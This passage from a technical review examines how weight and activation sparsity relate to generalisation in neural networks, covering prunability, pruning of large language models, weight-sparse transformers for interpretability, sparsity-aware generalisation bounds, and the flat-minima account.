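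They suggest explaining the pattern by how far the weights move from their initial values, since a network whose weights move less may memorise less. On handwritten digits, this distance peaked roughly where test accuracy was lowest, but the peak was much less distinct on the CIFAR datasets. One reason may be that rescaling the weights changes the distance without changing what the network does.

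When the pruned weights were restored at zero and training continued with a small learning rate, the networks soon overfitted badly. The earlier period of sparsity had therefore not made them permanently resistant to wrong labels.

### Sparsity found in a network and sparsity imposed on it

In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) test whether the amount of sparsity a trained network tolerates predicts how well it generalises. Their measure, prunability, is the smallest share of weights one can keep without raising training loss by more than 10%. Despite the name, a *low* value means that the network is easy to prune. They prune once, by magnitude, without retraining or test data.

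Across a large set of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that could lose a larger share of their weights to pruning tended to generalise better. This measure, called prunability, was competitive with most of the strongest existing predictors of generalisation. Widening a ResNet increased the number of weights it needed after pruning but reduced the share it needed. Test error also fell, so it tracked the share of weights rather than the number.

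Part of the motivation is a mathematical bound. If one can randomly remove a share $\alpha$ of the weights $w$ without raising training loss too much, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2+\ln(m/\delta)+\ln c}{2(m-1)}},$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $c$ is the number of values of $\alpha$ tried. A network that can lose 90% of its weights has a first term one fifth the size of that of a network with the same $\lVert w\rVert_2$ that can lose only 50%. But the bound applies to the randomly pruned networks, not to the original one, and Kuhn and colleagues note that it is too loose to be informative for many large networks. Their default measure also uses magnitude pruning, which the bound doesn't cover.

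This correlation doesn't mean that pruning would improve a network. Suppose one network keeps its low training loss with 10% of its weights, while another needs 40%. Prunability predicts that the first will do better on new data, but cutting the second to 10% would not give it whatever made the first easy to prune. For instance, the extra width in the ResNets could both improve generalisation and leave more weights to spare. With clean labels, Jin, Carbin and colleagues' comparison suggests that removing the weights contributes very little to generalisation.

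### Pruning large language models

Pruning can mildly improve image classifiers, but there is little sign that it improves language models. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares pruning methods on LLaMA-7B. SparseGPT, a one-shot method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, raised perplexity (lower is better) from 5.68 without pruning to 5.70 at 10% sparsity, 5.80 at 20%, 5.97 at 30% and 6.32 at 40%. At 50% sparsity, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.4% to 48.2% with magnitude pruning and to 55.2% with Wanda, which uses both weights and activations to choose what to remove.

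Much heavier one-shot pruning ruins these models. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) finds that simple methods get worse rapidly beyond 60% sparsity on LLaMA-2-13B. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, avoid part of the damage with ETAPS, a method that removes weights in 32 stages and trains a small set of corrections along the way. For LLaMA-2-7B, they report:

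| Sparsity | SparseGPT, perplexity | SparseGPT, accuracy | ETAPS, perplexity | ETAPS, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 60.2% | 5.47 | 60.2% |
| 70% | 27.8 | 41.7% | 11.0 | 49.2% |
| 80% | 119 | 32.5% | 14.2 | 44.5% |
| 90% | 1,369 | 32.2% | 21.0 | 38.8% |

Accuracy understates the collapse, because random guessing scores 25% or 50% on many tests of this kind. SparseGPT's accuracy hardly changes between 80% and 90% sparsity, although its perplexity rises more than tenfold.

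Whether a model is still usable at a given nominal sparsity can therefore depend on the pruning method. A larger model doesn't always lose less accuracy. With ETAPS at 70% sparsity, LLaMA-2-13B lost 7 points and LLaMA-2-7B lost 11, but at 90% both lost about 21.

The pattern of zeros also affects speed and accuracy. Some chips can speed up a model if two of every four consecutive weights are zero. This pattern makes the model 50% sparse but restricts which weights can be removed. *UniPruning* (2025) reports that pruning LLaMA2-13B to this pattern lowered its average accuracy from 58.2% to 51.2% with the best method tested and to 46.6% with magnitude pruning.

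These results don't rule out a benefit from sparsity in language models. One-shot methods skip the long retraining that accounts for the gain in image classifiers with clean labels. Language models also train on so much text that they may have less harmful memorisation for pruning to prevent.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Pruning usually starts with a trained network. Gao and colleagues instead kept language models sparse for much of their training on Python code, to make the models easier to understand. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving the same share of nonzero entries in each matrix. They did the same with biases and token embeddings. The share of nonzero entries fell gradually from 100% to its target over the first half of training. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later update made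 it large enough.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero worsened the model's predictions but made it easier to interpret. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both prediction and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

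They measured interpretability by the size of the circuit, the part of the network that a particular task needs. The measurement works as follows:

1. Choose a simple task with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark.
2. Learn which nodes (neurons and other single coordinates inside the model) to keep, and fix all the others at their average activation.
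3. Find the smallest set of nodes that achieves a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
4. Count the edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.
5. Take the geometric mean of the edge counts over 20 tasks, so that one huge circuit doesn't dominate the result.

At equal loss on the training text, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in the dense one. The circuit for quotation marks had only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Fixing a circuit's nodes at their average values, while leaving the rest of the model intact, severely damaged performance on the task, so the model does depend on these circuits.

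Some of the 16-fold difference may come from how edges are counted. The method removes nodes, not individual edges, so every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge, and almost every weight in a dense model is nonzero. If ten neurons read from ten coordinates, a dense model has about 100 edges between them, even if most are negligible. A sparse model with one nonzero weight in ten would have about 10. Removing negligible edges from both models before counting would make the comparison fairer, and Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal.

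A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), suggests that the advantage is more than numerical. It reports that one can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights individually in weight-sparse models, but not in dense ones. It also warns that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Small circuits can help predict where a model will fail on new inputs, even though circuit size doesn't measure generalisation. One of Gao and colleagues' models has to close a list with the right number of brackets, either one or two. Its circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the signal. As expected, the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and so did dense models of similar ability.

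## Theories linking activation sparsity to generalisation

A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 794,000 weights. If only 50 of the hidden neurons are active on a particular image, we could delete the other 950 and get the same output from the remaining 39,700 weights. Between two hidden layers the reduction is larger, because a weight matters only if the neurons at both ends are active. With 5% of each layer active, only 0.25% of the weights between them affect the output. Smaller models usually have better guarantees on test error, which suggests, but does not prove, that a sparse network generalises like a much smaller one.

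The trouble is that the next image may use a different 50 neurons.

### Sub-networks that change with the input

In the diagonal table from earlier, each of four inputs activates a different neuron. Only one neuron is active at a time, but the next layer can still give each input any label through the choice of four outgoing weights, so the network can memorise four random labels. A network with only one neuron, equally active on all four inputs, would have to give them all the same label.

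Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility by how closely, on average, the best network in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. If the complexity is low, every network in the class has a small gap between training and test loss. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi et al., 2024) bounds the complexity of networks with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU neurons, at most $k$ of which are active on any input. With $d$ input dimensions and $m$ training examples, the bound grows as $\sqrt{ndk/m}$, compared with $n/\sqrt{m}$ for a standard bound that ignores sparsity. The sparse bound is therefore better only if $dk$ is less than $n$. With 784 inputs and 10 active neurons, the hidden layer would need more than 7,840 neurons, even before counting a logarithmic factor.

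Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, removed the input dimension. Their bound is

$$C\,WR\,\min\Big\{k,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{nk}{m}}\,\ln^{3/2}(2m)\Big\} + \frac{kB}{\sqrt m},$$

where $R$ limits the length of the inputs, $W$ and $B$ limit the sizes of the weights and biases, and $C$ is a constant. Leaving out the logarithm, having 10 of 1,000 neurons active improves on the standard bound by a factor of 10. But with 50,000 examples the logarithmic factor is about 39, so the standard bound is still the better of the two. Whether a proof can avoid the logarithm is an open question.

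They also prove that the width $n$ cannot be removed from the bound. In their worst case, a larger version of the diagonal table, the neurons form $n/k$ groups, and each group responds to its own kind of input. With 1,000 neurons and 10 active, the network can label 100 kinds of input independently.

The intuition that a sparsely active network is effectively small is right in one case, when its neurons have no biases and at most $k$ of them are active on *every* possible input in a ball around zero. A neuron without a bias that is silent on an input $x$ is active on $-x$ (unless its weighted sum is exactly zero), so the network has at most $2k$ working neurons in total. With large enough biases, the dependence on width returns.

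### Neurons that stay silent

A generalisation bound for a whole class of networks has to hold for the worst network in the class. Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, instead start from one trained network and analyse how much its output changes when its weights change slightly. If the output hardly changes, the exact values of the weights don't matter much, so the network can't have stored much detail about its training examples in them.

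Inactive neurons help because they contribute nothing to the output, as long as they stay inactive when the weights change. The theory therefore counts only neurons whose weighted sums are far enough below zero to stay negative after the change. Suppose four neurons have weighted sums of 0.3, −0.01, −0.2 and −0.5, after dividing by the largest value a sum could have. Three are inactive, so the share of zeros is 75%. If each neuron's weights may change by up to 10% of the largest allowed norm, each sum may move by up to 0.1. The neuron at −0.01 could then become active, so only the last two count, and sparsity for this purpose is 50%.

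Muthukumar and Sulam call this safety margin the sparse local radius. For a chosen number of silent neurons $s$, it is how far the $s$-th most negative sum lies below zero. Increasing $s$ makes the radius smaller, so a sparser sub-network can tolerate less disturbance.

They turn this into a guarantee with a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound compares two probability distributions over networks: a prior, chosen without the training examples used in the bound, and a posterior, which here is the trained network with random noise added to its weights. The further the posterior is from the prior, the weaker the guarantee. Normally the guarantee covers the noisy networks, but it carries over to the trained network itself if the noise barely affects the output, and that is where the silent neurons come in. With $K$ hidden layers, the bound has the form

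$$\text{test error} \le E_{\text{margin}} + 2K\,E_{\text{radius}} + \tilde O\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/m}\right).$$

1. $E_{\text{margin}}$ is the share of training examples on which the right class doesn't beat the others by a required amount.
2. $E_{\text{radius}}$ is the share of training examples on which the chosen number of neurons is not silent by a wide enough margin in every layer. With two hidden layers, each 1% of such examples adds 4 percentage points to the bound.
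3. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the distance between the posterior and the prior. For Gaussian noise it is the squared distance between the trained weights and the prior's weights, divided by twice the variance of the noise. The $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors.

Sparsity lowers the required margin in the first term. It also allows more noise, which reduces KL. The amount of noise depends on an effective width, which for two neighbouring layers with $d_1$ and $d_0$ units, of which $s_1$ and $s_0$ are silent, is

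$$d_{\text{eff}} = \tfrac12\big[(d_1-s_1)\ln d_1 + (d_0-s_0)\ln d_0\big].$$

The inputs also count towards $d_{\text{eff}}$, and the theory treats all of them as active. For 784 pixels and 1,000 hidden neurons, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 6,070 if no neuron is silent and 2,960 if 900 are. Silencing 90% of the layer reduces the third term by only about 30%, other things being equal. The reduction would be much larger between two hidden layers that are both sparse.

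The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases, with inputs of bounded norm and training examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the test examples. It doesn't assume any particular degree of sparsity, and setting every $s$ to zero gives an improved version of an older bound that ignores sparsity. One has to fix the sparsity and noise levels in advance or search over a grid of them, which loosens the bound slightly.

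### When the bound is informative

Muthukumar and Sulam computed the bound for networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, with one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 neurons. Even the smallest network had more weights than training examples, and many bounds on test error exceed 100% in such cases, which makes them useless. With 100 neurons, their bound was below 100% if the prior was centred on a network already trained on 5% of the data, which is allowed because the error terms leave out those examples. With a prior centred on zero weights, the bound was close to 100%. Guessing digits at random gives an error of about 90%.

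The training also favoured a tight bound, because a penalty kept the weights close to the prior's, which directly reduces the KL divergence. Recomputing the bound with every $s$ set to zero, on the same networks and with the same prior, would show how much of the improvement comes from sparsity.

The share of weights in the stable active sub-network, calculated separately for each image, was smaller in wider networks, which probably explains why the bound didn't grow drastically with width. For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 10 outputs, that share is about 5% if a tenth of each hidden layer is active. The effect of width was strongest for tiny disturbances, and the published distributions are for a relative change of only 0.0001 in the weights.

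None of this tests whether the network with the lower bound also has the lower true error. Two networks with upper bounds of 60% and 80% could have true errors of 3% and 2% respectively. The bound also seems to loosen somewhat as width increases, so it might favour narrow networks, even though widening often lowers test error, as it did for Kuhn and colleagues' ResNets. Jiang and colleagues' procedure, which changes one training setting at a time, would be a fair test.

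Rescaling a neuron can distort such a ranking too. The bound divides every weighted sum in a layer by a limit on the largest neuron's weights, so multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 100 could shrink the other neurons' safety margins by a factor of up to 100. Avoiding this would require balancing the neurons first.

### Why training might produce sparsity

Other theories start from the opposite end and ask why activations become sparse at all. Li and colleagues, in the lazy neuron paper, proved that the first training step lowers activations in the last hidden layer on average. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* compares this with three other explanations, all from 2023, and finds that each needs a restriction that ordinary deep networks don't meet:

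| Cause of sparsity | Networks covered | Training steps covered | Special requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient step | Last hidden layer only | First | Random outgoing weights |
| Sharpness-aware training | Two layers | All | A modified training objective |
| Large training steps | Two layers, diagonal | All | Large step size |
| Noise in the inputs | Deep | All | Added Gaussian noise |
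| Flat minima | Deep | All | A trend that has only been measured |

Sharpness-aware training favours weights where the loss stays low even after a small change in the worst direction. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues report that this adds a component to the gradient that lowers neurons' weighted sums, so ReLU sets more of them to zero. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues studied ordinary training with large steps. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the mechanism as oscillation that drives the network towards sparse solutions while the loss stabilises. The proof covers a simplified "diagonal" network, and the result remains a conjecture for general networks. Bricken and colleagues found that adding noise to the training inputs makes activations sparser.

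These explanations could all be partly right. None of them relies on meaningful labels, which is consistent with sparsity appearing even in networks trained on noise.

### The flat-minima account

A minimum of the training loss is *flat* if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and *sharp* if they raise it a lot. The usual measure is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Although this measure is called "flatness", a low value means a flat minimum. The random choice of examples at each training step adds noise to the updates, and many researchers think this noise drives networks out of sharp minima.

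Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) link flat minima to sparsity in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*. They treat the output of the early layers as the input to the later ones, so a slight change to the early weights disturbs the later layers' inputs. At a flat minimum the loss barely changes, so the later layers must be resistant to such disturbances. Inactive ReLU neurons are one way to provide this resistance, because a small disturbance doesn't pass through them.

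There are other ways, such as small weights, or gradients that point in directions where the weight matrix has little effect. Peng and colleagues tried to rule these out. In ViT and T5, they found that most of the nonzero eigenvalues of the relevant matrix differed by a factor of at most 100 for most of training. This makes the explanation based on gradient direction less likely but does not rule it out, since a factor of 100 is still a sizeable difference.

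The 2026 extension, *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, replaces the earlier inequalities with an exact equation. The paper uses "activation sparsity" for the number of nonzero activations, so a lower value means a sparser layer, the reverse of the usual convention. We call this number the active count.

The equation is easy to derive for a layer that processes one input vector $x$ at a time. Let $z_i$ be neuron $i$'s weighted sum and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its activation. The gradient with respect to the weight from input coordinate $j$ to neuron $i$ is $g_i\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x_j$. Squaring this and adding over all the weights gives

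$$\lVert x\rVert^2\sum_i g_i^2\,\sigma'(z_i)^2.$$

For ReLU, the slope $\sigma'(z_i)$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is silent, so the sum has one term per active neuron. Averaging over the training examples and rearranging,

$$\text{average active count} = \frac{\text{augmented flatness}}{\text{average of } \lVert x\rVert^2 g_i^2 \text{ over active neurons}}.$$

Augmented flatness is the Hessian trace plus a correction, and for cross-entropy it equals the average squared gradient of the loss on single examples.

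The correction can be large. If a two-class network gives the right class a probability of 99% and we vary only the final score, the ordinary flatness measure is 0.0099, but augmented flatness is 0.0001. The two measures agree on average if the labels are as random as the network's probabilities imply, which is rarely true of training examples that a network has learned well.

Transformers need a further adjustment because they use the same weights for every token. If one token's gradient for a weight is 1 and another's is −1, the gradients cancel, even though both tokens have active neurons. The equation therefore uses an imaginary copy of the network in which each token has its own feed-forward weights. The equation is exact, but it measures the flatness of this copy rather than of the network being trained.

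### Counting slopes instead of activations

The derivation counts neurons whose activation function has a nonzero slope. The 2026 paper calls this *derivative sparsity* (the 2023 version called it gradient sparsity). For ReLU, these are exactly the active neurons, but for SiLU the two can differ. A SiLU neuron with a weighted sum of 0 has an activation of 0 but a slope of 0.5, so a small change in the input still changes the output. At a weighted sum of about −1.28, the activation is −0.28 but the slope is 0.

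To see which quantity training reduces, the researchers trained the image model ViT with each of four activation functions. Each function had a flat stretch, shifted left or right, where the output was 1.6 or −1.6 instead of 0. In most layers, training moved at least 70% of the values onto the flat stretch, wherever it was. Those neurons had nonzero activations, so counting zeros would have made the layers look dense. This may also explain why networks with tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1, don't show activation sparsity.

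A neuron on a flat part of its activation function can be skipped, just like a silent one. One can add its constant contribution to the next layer's biases and leave the neuron out of both the forward pass and the gradient computation. Derivative sparsity is therefore the more consistent measure for comparing activation functions, at least in these tests, which used one architecture on one small dataset, CIFAR-10. The researchers also designed the functions and added extra trainable biases to strengthen the effect. For GELU and SiLU, slopes are almost never exactly zero, so measuring derivative sparsity still requires choosing a cutoff.

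### From sparse to flat to generalising

Sparse networks do not reliably sit in flat loss minima, and networks in flat minima do not reliably generalise well. Flatness therefore does not justify treating the share of silent neurons as an easily computed sign of good generalisation.

The active count depends on three other quantities in the equation, so a layer can become sparser while its minimum becomes sharper. Suppose a layer's inputs have a squared norm of 768, 200 neurons are active, and the average squared gradient is 0.0001. Augmented flatness is then 15.4, where a higher value means a sharper minimum. If the active count falls to 100 while the average squared gradient rises to 0.0004, augmented flatness doubles to 30.7. The researchers found a similar pattern in ViT on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Augmented flatness rose during training, but the product of the squared input norm and the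 average squared gradient rose faster, so the active count fell. They acknowledge that they can't explain these changes theoretically.

Input norms give a second way to change sparsity. In a Transformer, a normalisation step with trainable scale factors sets the size of each feed-forward layer's input. The researchers kept these factors from falling below 1, which kept the denominator large in ViT, and a trial without this limit improved sparsity much less. (The trial also allowed larger gradients, so it isn't a clean comparison.)

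Flatness can also change while the network's function and active neurons stay the same. If we divide a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10, the gradient with respect to its activation becomes 10 times as large, and the neuron's contribution to the flatness measure for the incoming weights becomes 100 times as large. A minimum can therefore be made as sharp as we like without losing test accuracy. Dinh and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that sharp minima can generalise.

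Flat minima can also generalise badly, and sparse activations can be the reason. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and squared error. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle only at minima where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most $2/\eta$, so large steps lead to flat minima. But each neuron's contribution to the Hessian is averaged over all the training examples, so a neuron that is active on only a few of them can have very large weights while barely affecting the Hessian.

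The effect gets worse in high dimensions. For inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, a neuron whose boundary lies at distance $t$ from the centre counts towards the flatness limit roughly in proportion to $(1-t)^{d+2}$. At $t=0.9$, this factor is 0.001 in one dimension and $10^{-12}$ in ten. A high-dimensional ball also has room for a huge number of such neurons, each active in its own small region near the surface. Liang and colleagues call this *neural shattering*, because the neurons break the data into small pieces.

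In the worst case, the generalisation gap of flat solutions provably shrinks no faster than $m^{-2/(d+1)}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the dimension. Halving this lower bound takes about 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and 47 million times as much in 50. For solutions that weight decay keeps small, the guaranteed upper bound on the gap shrinks as $m^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data in any dimension.

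They also trained networks of 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy examples of a simple linear function in 10 dimensions:

| Training | Neurons' activity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Large steps, no weight decay | Each active on at most 10% of examples | 1.105 |
| Small steps, weight decay | All remain active | 0.055 |

These figures make sense only as errors against the true function without noise, although the paper's text calls them training errors. The noise has a variance of 1, so a training error of 0.055 would mean that the *second* network had memorised the noise. Measured against the true function, a network that has fitted the noise would be expected to have an error of about 1, while always answering zero would give an error of only 0.083. By the usual count, the worse network is at least 90% sparse, a level also found in well-trained image models.

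The comparison changes the step size and the weight decay together, so it can't separate their effects. The data is also artificial and fills a ball evenly, unlike real images. But the comparison clearly shows that a sparse network at a flat minimum can generalise worse than a dense one.

The earlier bounds would not have guaranteed low test error for this network, which generalises poorly, because its rarely active neurons have large weights. These weights increase the KL term in Muthukumar and Sulam's bound and the factor $W$ in the bound by Li, Sha and colleagues. In both theories, sparsity gives a useful guarantee only if the weights also stay small.
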